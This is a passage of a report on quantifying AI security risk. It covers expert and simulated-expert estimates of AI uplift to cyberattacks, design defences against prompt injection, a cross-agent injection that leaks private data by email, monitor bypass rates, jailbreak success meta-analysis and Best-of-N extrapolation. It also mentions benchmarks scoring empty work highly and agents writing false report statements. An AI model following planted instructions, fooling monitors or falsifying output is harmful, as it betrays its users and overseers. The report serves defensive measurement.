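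The method starts with scenarios that each combine a type of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, with a type of target and a type of attack. The examples in the methodology allow 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues narrowed these to nine by favouring historically common attacks, removing unrealistic pairings and near-duplicates, and keeping only scenarios where they expected AI to make a difference. One of the nine is a ransomware attack on a small company by an organised criminal group.

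They then model each scenario with four risk factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The model calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chances of the attack's steps, which it takes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. A full attack tree for a typical company network was considered but rejected because no single network is typical, data on specific networks is sparse, and experts would have had too many branches to estimate. Instead, each relevant tactic either succeeds or fails, and the attack needs all of them to succeed. Experts estimate the chance of each tactic conditional only on the one before it. This shortcut is safe if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones. Otherwise, it can miss the kind of dependence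 that turned 6% into 9%.

Murray and colleagues then used incident data and case studies to set baseline values for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. One specialist reviewed each model. To check that reviewers were paying attention, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This shows that he could spot planted errors, but not that the other nine values were right.

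The method uses benchmark results as indicators to estimate what AI adds. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each risk factor, an expert considers increasingly difficult tasks from one of these benchmarks and estimates what the factor's value would be if each task were the hardest an AI could solve.

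The experts answered under the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a version of the Delphi method in which experts give separate estimates, see one another's answers and then revise their own. Each estimate consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts use the discussion to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, not to reach agreement, and the organisers combine the final answers mathematically.

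This is a lot of work for the experts. The small-company ransomware model has ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert makes 50 estimates. Each estimate has four numbers, so an expert gives 200 numbers in each of two rounds, along with written reasons. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. To limit the work, the researchers did not ask about any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time without AI.

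They could not repeat this for all nine scenarios, so they also used simulated experts. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five detailed professional profiles, such as that of a specialist in simulated attacks, and asked it for estimates in each role. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. For eight of the nine scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect come entirely from these simulated experts.

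Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation turns the ranges into a distribution of yearly damage. Each run takes all its values from a single expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about one factor stays pessimistic about the others. This preserves some of the shared error that independent draws would average out.

#### What the estimates showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, the models implied that the best AI of late 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. No single risk factor drove the increases, and AI seemed to raise both the number and the quality of attacks. Estimated damage was even higher at the capability level needed to solve the hardest benchmark tasks.

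Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage by top-level state attackers and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts also gave much narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages further. At least part of the apparent fall in risk therefore comes from how a language model estimates ranges.

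Human and simulated experts can be compared only on the ransomware model for small companies. Their probability estimates were close, with the simulated ones within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high. The agreement on probabilities is encouraging for anyone interested only in the chance of success, though both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

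The human experts also disagreed with each other. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should be less certain and give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range averaged only 0.38, and varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One participant apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value a third as large.

An earlier pilot shows where such disagreement can come from. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group succeeds at a single step, creating malware. The 25% baseline was itself an estimate by professional forecasters. Only seven experts gave estimates for every task, and the organisers dropped the responses of two experts who misunderstood the question. The remaining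 estimates were 30% to 35% with the AI of early 2025, and 40% to 65% with an AI that could solve the hardest tasks.

The pilot's experts worked in two groups, whose estimates diverged. One group thought that an AI able to solve hard exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that solving self-contained exercises was weak evidence of being able to help with the messy work of building real malware. For the second-hardest task, final estimates were 55% to 60% in the first group and 33% in the second. More exercises of the same kind would not settle this, because the groups disagreed about what solving them implies for real malware development.

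#### What remains unvalidated

Murray and colleagues call their results "illustrative" and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The results are hypothetical in this report's terms because they are estimates about real attackers. The models leave out how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks and the likelihood that a higher chance of success would attract more attackers. They also allow no partial success within a tactic and probably understate rare but very costly outcomes.

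The largest gap is that there are no outcomes to compare the estimates with. Murray and colleagues checked their simulated experts against human ones and against benchmark difficulty, but they point out that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They hope to preregister predictions for uplift studies, experiments that compare how people perform with and without AI. They also suggest checking data on real attacks for the predicted changes, although AI and attackers' habits are changing so fast that causes would be hard to separate.

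### What a design can rule out

Sometimes a system's design makes one step of an attack impossible. That step's probability is then known to be zero, and multiplying it by the probabilities of the other steps gives zero for the whole attack, however uncertain those other values are. For example, if the email assistant could send mail only to addresses that the user had typed, planted text could not get the private document to a stranger's address, even if the model followed the planted text every time.

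*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) generalizes this into the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. This restriction makes agents less flexible. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current class of language models.

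CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) is a much-studied design of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted content, and writes a short program for the task. A separate "quarantined" model extracts information from the untrusted content but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks a security policy before every action.

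If a user asks an email assistant built this way to summarise the morning's mail, the program fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarise them and displays the result. It contains no step that sends anything, and nothing in the mail can add one. But if the user asks the assistant to answer a message, the program does contain a send step, and planted text may influence what goes into it. Protection then depends on the policy. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that a related design, FIDES, stopped every attack in the benchmark with suitable policies, but that practical attacks got through when the policy checks were switched off.

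The guarantee rests on several assumptions. One is that the user's own request is trustworthy. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that the guarantee fails if someone tricks the user into pasting in hostile text. Another is that the interpreter tracks data correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that features CaMeL's interpreter inherits from Python make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. A third is that the policies people write cover what matters. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks each action as it comes up, so it has no natural way to express a rule about a whole task, such as requiring an agent to resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes.

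Some harms lie outside the guarantee even when all of this holds. Planted text can still make a summary false, because producing a summary is what the user asked for. CaMeL's creators also demonstrated side channels, through which information leaks indirectly without a forbidden action. Testing is needed to determine how much less useful the design makes the agent. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

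A guarantee for each part of a system may not hold for the whole. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted text in a database that one of them read. A coordinating agent included a summary of the data in its instructions to a third agent. The third agent treated everything in those instructions as a trusted request and emailed private data to an outside address. Each agent had followed its own rules, but untrusted data became trusted when it passed between them, which is a route that an attack tree could miss.

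Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured success rates on a benchmark for groups of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with a version that keeps untrusted data separate as it moves between agents. Anyone who did not know about the attack through the coordinator would take the 0.2% for near-perfect protection. In a smaller experiment, a different attack failed in all five trials against CaMeL on each agent. Five failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, so confidence in that result has to come almost entirely from the argument about the system's design.

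Finally, the code has to work as designed. Aljumaily and colleagues built several monitors that check an agent's proposed actions and tried 33 working attack variants on each. A simple list of permitted tools let 27 through. A monitor with basic checks on the details of each action let 18 through, and a more careful version of the same checks let 6 through, although the two versions would look the same on a diagram. A monitor that tied permissions to the user's task let only 1 through.

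The researchers then put the strictest monitor in front of their two real models. Over 156 runs each, the models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs, and the attack got past the monitor and succeeded in 1.3% and 7.7%. In a simulated worst case, where the model always obeys the attacker, the monitor blocked every action the researchers rated as severe, but 23% of runs still had some unauthorised effect. These effects came from misuse of permitted actions, such as writing false statements in a report the agent was supposed to write, which more checks on the details of actions would not prevent.

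### Whether design analysis can replace testing

Some security specialists think the field relies too much on test scores. Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that benchmarks do not measure AI capabilities properly, let alone security, which is a property of a whole system. It cites research from UC Berkeley in which eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents gave near-perfect scores to programs that had completed no tasks. The institute compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when specialists concentrated on breaking into finished products. Over the following decades they moved on to examining code, analysing architectural risks, and assessing how organisations build software. The institute expects a similar shift to help with AI, and recommends good assurance processes in the meantime.

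Schneier (2026) called the work a "good report" in *On AI Security*. McGraw (2026), the institute's co-founder, repeated its argument in the abstract for a November talk, *No Security Meter for AI*, but neither source adds new evidence.

The argument is strong against treating a good score as proof of security, but weaker against measurement itself. A benchmark that awards points for unfinished work is badly scored, but if a test ends with a private document in a stranger's inbox, the attack has worked. Design analysis yields no tested success rate. CAISI and its British counterpart raised the success rate against one model from 11% to 81% by changing the attacks and not the model, so no one could have derived either number from a diagram of the agent. A review of an organisation's processes records how carefully people work, not how often attacks succeed. The institute acknowledges that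 its approach still provides no security meter.

The history of defences that work inside the model supports both sides. Narisetty and colleagues recount how Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each of twelve published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Earlier tests of most of the twelve had found attack success rates near zero. Those tests had misled people about security, as the institute would expect, but it took better tests to show this.

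Defences that act outside the model have had much less of this scrutiny. Narisetty and colleagues made a start by testing Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against rules for the task. On a small open model, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They tried only one handwritten attack template, and left open whether an attack optimised with access to the model's internals would succeed more often.

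## Estimating success from published results

An analyst can also estimate a hypothetical success rate by looking up how often attacks succeeded against similar systems and adjusting for the differences. The analyst searches for studies, records each rate with the conditions it was measured under, discards rates that don't measure the quantity being estimated, and pools the rest. Finally, the analyst widens the estimated range because none of the studies tested the new system.

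### Finding and matching the studies

Published results are difficult to search because researchers have not agreed on names for attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) covers 932 papers on attacks against language models and sorts more than 6,300 mentions of attacks into 2,521 groups. One attack, GCG, appears under 29 names in 376 of the papers. An analyst who searches for only one of those names will miss results, and counting two names as two attacks overstates how varied the evidence is.

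Each published success rate should be recorded with the system and its version, the date, the goals, the number of attempts, the judge and any defences. For example, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports that 102 of 108 attacks (94.4%) succeeded. The record should note that the three commercial models had knowledge cutoffs between August 2023 and June 2024, and that 4 of 108 control dialogues, which contained no attack, also counted as successes. It should also give each model's results separately, because attacks succeeded in all 36 dialogues with each of two models but in 30 of 36 with the third.

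The analyst then compares each record with the target quantity, since studies with different goals, budgets or judges measure different things. For the email assistant, the analyst would exclude the medical result because bad medical advice is a different harm from a leaked document and the models are old. No rule sets how close a match has to be, so a strict analyst may keep two studies while a lenient one may keep thirty, most of which measure something else.

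Some mismatches don't show in a published table. *Jailbreak Foundry* describes a second pass over its code for six attacks, after which one attack came no closer to its published rate. The paper tentatively attributes this to details such as message formatting and default limits on answer length, which a reviewer is even less likely to match.

### Pooling the rates

Analysts usually pool rates with a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that each study has its own true rate and that these rates vary around an average. They often work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. Log-odds can take any value, so an interval calculated on that scale stays between 0% and 100% when converted back to a rate. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions*, a meta-analysis of biomedical exam results, pools scores this way.

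For study i, with sᵢ successes and fᵢ failures, the log-odds and their approximate sampling variance are

yᵢ = ln(sᵢ / fᵢ)

vᵢ = 1/sᵢ + 1/fᵢ

The pooled average of k studies is

μ = (w₁y₁ + … + wₖyₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ), with wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

and its standard error (SE) is 1/√(w₁ + … + wₖ). The term τ² is the variance of the true rates between studies, on the log-odds scale. If it is zero, the studies differ only by chance and the large ones dominate the average. If it is large, all studies get nearly equal weight, because even a huge study reveals the true rate of only one system.

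A common estimate of τ², which DerSimonian and Laird published in 1986, starts from how much the studies disagree:

Q = Σ aᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)², with aᵢ = 1/vᵢ

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σaᵢ − Σaᵢ² / Σaᵢ)

Here ȳ is the average of the log-odds, weighted by aᵢ. Chance alone would make Q about k − 1, so only the excess counts towards τ². If Q is less than k − 1, the analyst sets τ² to zero.

The formulas give no finite value when a study has no failures or no successes, as with the two medical models where all 36 attacks worked. Analysts often add 0.5 to both counts, which gives ln(36.5 / 0.5), or about 4.3. The 0.5 is arbitrary and can noticeably affect the result in a small study.

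Suppose that five studies of other email assistants survive the matching, each with 100 goals. All the rates here are illustrative.

| Study | Successes | Log-odds | Sampling variance | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2.20 | 0.111 | 18% |
| B | 20 | −1.39 | 0.063 | 20% |
| C | 25 | −1.10 | 0.053 | 20% |
| D | 35 | −0.62 | 0.044 | 21% |
| E | 50 | 0.00 | 0.040 | 21% |

Q is about 41, when chance alone would give about 4, and τ² is 0.52. The pooled log-odds are −1.03, which converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.03), or 26%.

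### The average and the next system

Two different ranges can go with that 26%, and they are easy to confuse. A confidence interval covers the average rate across systems like the five in the table. A prediction interval covers the rate of one new system of the same kind, which is what the owner of the email assistant wants to know. Their formulas are

confidence interval: μ ± t × SE

prediction interval: μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

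where t is a multiplier that allows for the number of studies, about 2.78 for five studies and a 95% interval. With an SE of 0.34, the confidence interval runs from 12% to 48%, and the prediction interval from 4% to 77%.

More studies would narrow the confidence interval but would barely narrow the prediction interval, because the systems differ. Even with an unlimited number of studies, the same scatter would leave a prediction interval of about 8% to 60%. The worst approach would be to add up the successes, 140 out of 500, and treat them as a single test. That would give an interval of 24% to 32%, which excludes the results of four of the five studies.

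Results from real studies can vary as much as those in the invented example. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* pools 39 studies and finds an average accuracy of 63.7%, with a confidence interval of 60% to 67% and a prediction interval of 30% to 92%. I², the share of the variation between studies that goes beyond chance, is 91.5%, compared with 90% in the example. A reader who saw only the confidence interval would be misled about how well the next model might do on a dental exam.

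The prediction interval also assumes that the new system comes from the same population as the old ones. If the email assistant runs on a newer model, the analyst has to allow for the difference, usually by judgement. Suppose the analyst thinks the new model could differ from the old ones in either direction and gives the difference a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. The term under the square root becomes τ² + SE² + 1, and the range grows to between 1% and 93%, so the published results barely narrow down the rate.

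### How much attack results vary

Meta-analyses of exam scores are easy to find, but there seem to be none of attack success rates, and so no published estimates of τ² or I² for them. The large reviews in this field classify attacks or quote ranges. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 272 studies, then ran 20 attacks under a single protocol because they thought the published rates depended too much on each study's settings to be compared. They tried 16 attacks on the six models they could access only through an interface, using the same 100 harmful requests.

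| Model | No attack | Average of 16 attacks | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 4.7% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3% | 9.2% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 11.0% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 38.9% | 94% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 26% | 46.1% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 49.2% | 91% |

The rates varied this much even with the same judge and requests. Published studies also differ in their judges and requests, so their rates probably vary even more. Small choices can change the rate a lot. One of the attacks uses a second language model as an assistant, and its success rate against Qwen3 8B ranged from 27% to 61% depending on which assistant Hong and colleagues gave it.

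Results also vary with the choice of prompts. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) estimates that, within one study, success varied with a standard deviation of 1.92 between prompts on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.66 between participants. If a typical prompt worked half the time, one that was a standard deviation more effective would work 87% of the time, and one that was a standard deviation less effective would work 13% of the time. Averaging over many prompts smooths out most of this variation, but two studies that draw their prompts from different collections can still get very different averages.

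### Why published rates tend to be too high

Researchers have more reason to write a paper about an attack that works than about one that fails. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, notes that attack and defence findings may reflect selective reporting. It warns against treating either academic attack papers or developers' safety reports as an unbiased census, and recommends that researchers register their protocols in advance and preserve null results. Developers' reports may well be biased in the opposite direction, since a low attack success rate makes a product look good, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

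In the invented example, if study A had gone unpublished because only 10% of its attacks worked, the pooled average would be 32% instead of 26%. The estimate of τ² would also fall from 0.52 to 0.32, making the remaining studies look more consistent.

Statistical checks are unlikely to reveal the gap. The standard ones look for a relationship between a study's result and its precision, on the assumption that imprecise studies get published only when their results are striking. But the sampling variance of log-odds depends on the rate, so this relationship appears even when nothing is missing. In the table, studies A and E have the same number of goals, but A's variance is nearly three times E's. The meta-analysis of biomedical exam questions omitted these checks, citing insufficient evidence that they are justified for proportions.

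Selection also happens within papers. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that researchers tend to use the variants of an attack to choose settings, when they could report the full range of results. It cites an attack whose success rate against Claude 2, a model from 2023, was 24% with one programming language and 74% with another. A reader who takes only the higher rate from such a paper learns how well the attack works after tuning, which is useful for assessing a determined attacker but not a typical one.

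Abstracts often give the best case. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, compared harmful requests made at the end of a five-step conversation with the same requests made on their own. According to the abstract, the conversation raised success rates for OpenAI's GPT models by as much as 32 percentage points. That figure comes from two of the seven models on one of two categories of request. Averaged over both categories, the change ranged from a fall of 0.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a rise of 21.1 for GPT-4o Mini, with a mean rise of about 7 across all seven models. For two of the GPT models, the conversation lowered the success rate on offensive content, by 7.8 and 10.6 points. The abstract is accurate, but an analyst who entered 32 points in a review would overstate the average effect more than fourfold.

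Reviews can repeat these high figures. The abstract of *Jailbreaking LLMs*, a survey of work from 2022 to 2025, reports success rates of 80% to 94% for attacks without inside access on proprietary models. Hong and colleagues' average across their six models was 26.5%. The models and methods differ, so both figures could be correct. But the survey's range is similar to the strongest attack's success rates on the three weakest models in the table above.

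Finally, the literature always lags behind the technology, because papers take months to appear, reviews take longer, and researchers keep using models they already know. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) shows how much this can matter. It tested the same kinds of injection attack on five models, and the average success rate was 89.7% on Qwen2.5 7B, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. The last two are about 2.4 apart on the log-odds scale. An analyst who applied the same shift to the invented email studies would lower the average from 26% to about 3%. But an analyst who had only old results could not know how large the shift should be, and part of this one may reflect the difference between developers.

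A few biases instead make the risk look lower than it is. Attacks improve over time, as models do, so a rate from an old attack may understate what a current attacker could do. Weak models can also appear safer than they are. Hong and colleagues found that Ministral 8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of requests with no attack but only 24.8% on average under attack, apparently because it often failed to understand the disguised requests. A more capable model might understand them, so the lower rate would be a poor guide to that model's safety.

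### Forecasting results from a description

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested how well forecasters can predict a result from a description of the experiment, mostly for capabilities rather than attacks. Their dataset, EVALCAST, contains 2,290 pairs of descriptions and scores from 1,519 papers. Each description covers the task, data collection, scoring method and prompting method, but omits the name of the test and all results. The forecaster reads the description and predicts a score from 0 to 100. To check for leaks, people compared 60 descriptions with the original papers. None revealed the score, but one failed the anonymity check.

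The language model GPT-5 forecast 1,523 results from 2025, all published after its training data ended, and was off by 14.8 points on average. Guessing the average score every time would have been off by 23.0 points on average. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5, because the average score comes from the test results themselves and a real forecaster would not know it. An average error of 14.8 points is still large. If the errors followed a bell curve, about one forecast in twenty would be off by more than 36 points.

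The dataset includes 63 results from safety tests, on which GPT-5's average error was 15.8 points. These are the closest results in EVALCAST to attack success rates, but they are not very close, and Park and colleagues do not describe them that way. They also give no separate baseline for these results, so it is unclear how much better GPT-5 did than guessing.

Searching the literature for related papers helped GPT-5 only a little. When Park and colleagues let it search with the source papers blocked, its error on the older results fell from 14.7 to 14.0 points. The error of Qwen3 32B, a weaker model, rose from 19.6 to 20.8. They also collected 79 new results from 52 papers and had GPT-5 forecast them before search engines had indexed the papers. With search, its error was 14.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the average. Its error was 9.3 points on the 23 forecasts in which it expressed more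 than 50% confidence, so its confidence was somewhat informative.

People also found the task hard. Seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning each predicted 20 accuracy scores from the same descriptions. They had two or three minutes for each prediction and didn't look anything up. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average. GPT-5 did better on the same items. This was a small pilot, and specialists with a day to read the literature might do much better.

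Forecasting which of two tests would be harder was easier than forecasting either score. Park and colleagues compared parts of the same benchmark under identical settings, and GPT-5 put them in the right order well over half the time, more often when the true gap was large. In one example, it predicted that GPT-4o would solve 68% of a set of quick radio puzzles and 14% of a set meant to take listeners days. The actual scores were 65% and 6%. The second forecast was more than double the true score, but the two forecasts would still have led to the right choice of which set was worth developing.

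Among the 100 largest errors on accuracy scores, GPT-5 most often predicted a score too close to random guessing or underestimated how mistakes add up over several steps. Attack success rates may be even harder to predict, because they have no random-guessing score to start from and an attack on an agent usually takes several steps. EVALCAST also covers only two target models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading forecaster. A newer model might do better, but the 14.8 points don't indicate by how much.

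### An effect that did not carry over

Analysts sometimes borrow an effect instead of a rate, by assuming that whatever makes one kind of misbehaviour more likely will do the same for another. A pair of experiments from 2026 shows how this can fail. Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, gave 11 models questions that included some with no valid answer, along with an instruction not to decline. Accuracy fell significantly in eight of them, by up to 30 percentage points, largely because they made up answers. (The "compliance" in the title means obeying that instruction, not carrying out harmful requests.)

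In a follow-up, the same researcher asked whether a gradual approach would make fabrication worse. Kumarappan and Mujoo's result suggested that it would, since their conversations had made harmful answers more likely. The follow-up measured how often eight models correctly declined to invent facts about fictional places. They did so 53.7% of the time with the instruction alone and 54.3% of the time when they first answered three ordinary factual questions. The 0.6-point difference is too small to detect and is in the opposite direction from the one expected.

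If the 637 responses in each condition are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +6 points. This rules out a difference near 32 points but not a small one. The researcher states that the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Under the same assumption, the chance is closer to 40%, and lower after the correction for multiple comparisons. Comparing responses to the same questions could increase the chance, but by an unknown amount.

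The researcher put the probability that the effect would carry over at 65% to 75% before the experiment and 15% to 25% afterwards. But both ranges come from a write-up produced after the result was known, so the first is a reconstruction rather than a tested forecast. The measurement also has weaknesses. A fixed text rule and a language model both scored the responses, and their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the eight models, designed and ran the experiment as an agent, though the text rule did the main scoring.

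It is also unclear why the effect did not carry over. Kumarappan and Mujoo's conversations escalated step by step towards the harmful request, while the follow-up's opening questions were harmless and did not escalate. The two studies also tested different misbehaviours, and either difference could explain the result. Studies that look alike in a summary often differ in several ways at once.

Another result from the follow-up reversed when the subject changed. Answering three real geography questions beforehand raised the rate of correct refusals on fictional places from 53.7% to 72.2%. When real medical questions preceded one about a fictional drug, the rate was 42.2%, compared with 70.5% for the instruction alone on medical, legal and technical questions. The two scoring methods barely agreed on this part (kappa was 0.08), so replication is needed to confirm that an effect's direction can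 depend on the topic.

### Using the literature to set priorities

Published results for one model can show which attacks will work best on another, even when they don't accurately predict the success rates. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, attacks that tried to make the model falsify its output worked best on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5, and attacks that tried to override its instructions worked worst. Someone who had only the GPT-4o results would have correctly chosen to try falsification first on Claude Sonnet 5. But falsification succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-4o and 45% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5, so an estimate based on the GPT-4o rate would have been 55 percentage points too high.

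Rankings can be unreliable too, especially rankings of broad categories. Hong and colleagues found that one category led by 2.3 points but trailed by 1.7 when they left out a single attack. The strongest attack also differed between models. It makes sense to test several attacks that did well in the literature rather than rely on the published order to choose one.

A success rate estimated from published results is more reliable when there are many closely matched studies, their results vary little more than chance would explain, and the new system resembles the ones they tested. Attack research seldom meets these conditions. The five invented studies would not justify telling the email assistant's owner to expect a success rate of 26%, but they would be reason enough to test for hijacking before launch. Even at the bottom of the prediction interval, 4%, an attacker would succeed at one goal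 in 25.

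## Extending a small measurement to untested conditions

A small test of the email assistant would give its owner a figure for that specific system, which published results cannot. The figure would hold only for the conditions tested. A real attacker may be more persistent or more skilled than the testers, and the assistant may be used in settings that nobody simulated. If millions of people use it, even a very rare failure will happen to someone. Any figure an analyst calculates for these conditions from the test is an extrapolation, and its reliability depends on what the analyst assumes will stay the same.

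### More attempts

Testers often make one attempt at each goal and then want to know what a persistent attacker could do. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

ASR(K) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose 6% of single attempts on the email assistant succeed. The formula then gives a 46% chance (1 − 0.94^10) that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

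That answer is right only if every goal is equally easy to reach. Suppose half of the goals have a 12% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, perhaps because a safeguard always blocks them. A test with one attempt per goal would still give 6% on average. But ten attempts per goal would succeed on 72% of the vulnerable goals, which is 36% of all goals, and more attempts could never raise the overall success rate above 50%.

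| Attempts per goal | Every goal at 6% | Half at 12%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 46% | 36% |
| 25 | 79% | 48% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 50% |

The columns differ because early attempts achieve the easy goals, so later attempts face mostly hard ones. In the mixed case, a goal that ten attempts have failed to achieve is probably one for which no attempt ever works, so the eleventh attempt succeeds only 2.6% of the time. The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, whenever goals differ in success rate. (1 − p)^K is a convex function of p, so its average over the goals is higher than its value at the average p, and the formula underestimates how many goals remain unachieved after K attempts. This is probably why the formula overestimated the success rate in CAISI's test with 25 attempts.

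The formula's estimate can also be too low. It gives every attempt the same chance of success, but an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the next try. The estimate can be too high if a user blocks the sender after one odd message and ends the series early. Judge error may also account for part of the rise with K.

### Estimating how much requests differ

An evaluator could try to correct this by making several attempts at each request, estimating a separate success rate for each, applying the formula to each rate and averaging the results. This tends to err in the opposite direction. A request with a true success rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts. The evaluator would then record its rate as zero and predict that it never succeeds, although 1,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one success.

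Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by modelling how success rates vary across requests. They assume that the rates follow a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many requests have rates close to zero. They choose the α and β that make the observed success counts most likely, so they treat a request with no successes in 100 attempts as evidence of a low rate, not proof of a zero rate.

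Under this model, the share of requests that survive K attempts shrinks, for large K, in proportion to a power of K:

1 − ASR(K) ≈ C × K^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. If the evaluator has already measured the rate for m attempts, dividing the expression for K by the expression for m removes C:

ASR(K) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(m)) × (m / K)^α

For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%. With a larger α, the rate would climb faster. (The paper describes the effect of α the other way round in one passage, but its formulas leave no doubt.)

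To test the method, Feng and colleagues used 159 harmful requests, three attacks, two models and two judges. They predicted the success rate for 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, then compared it with the observed rate. These are the results with the judge that produced the largest errors:

| Attack and model | Observed | Separate rate per request | Beta model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini | 72.2% | 58.9% | 70.0% |
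| ADV-LLM on Llama 3.1 8B | 99.3% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Text augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Text augmentation on Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1 on GPT-4.1-mini | 98.4% | 90.3% | 97.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1 on Llama 3.1 8B | 92.7% | 73.3% | 90.6% |

Over all twelve combinations, the Beta model was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for separate rates. Five of the combinations were easy cases, with observed rates above 98%. On the other seven, the Beta model's average error was 2.3 points, which is still small. Nine of its twelve predictions were too low, so a cautious evaluator might add a small margin.

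The method also works with much smaller tests. In one combination, it used ten attempts per request to predict a rate of 93.05% for 50 attempts, and the observed rate was 93.3%. It can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In three cases, it estimated that 95% of requests would succeed after 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the observed numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

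Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, text augmentation succeeded less often than ADV-LLM with one attempt per request but more often with 15. Ranking the attacks by their single-attempt results would therefore misidentify the more successful one for an attacker who can try 15 times.

All of this evidence comes from extending a test about two- to tenfold, on models that are now old, with the same requests, attack and judge throughout. The Beta distribution also assumes that every request would eventually succeed given enough attempts. A Beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the mixed case above predicts 38% for ten attempts, close to the true 36%, but about 98% for 1,000 attempts, when the true figure is 50%. A distribution that fits well for a few attempts can therefore predict poorly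 for many more.

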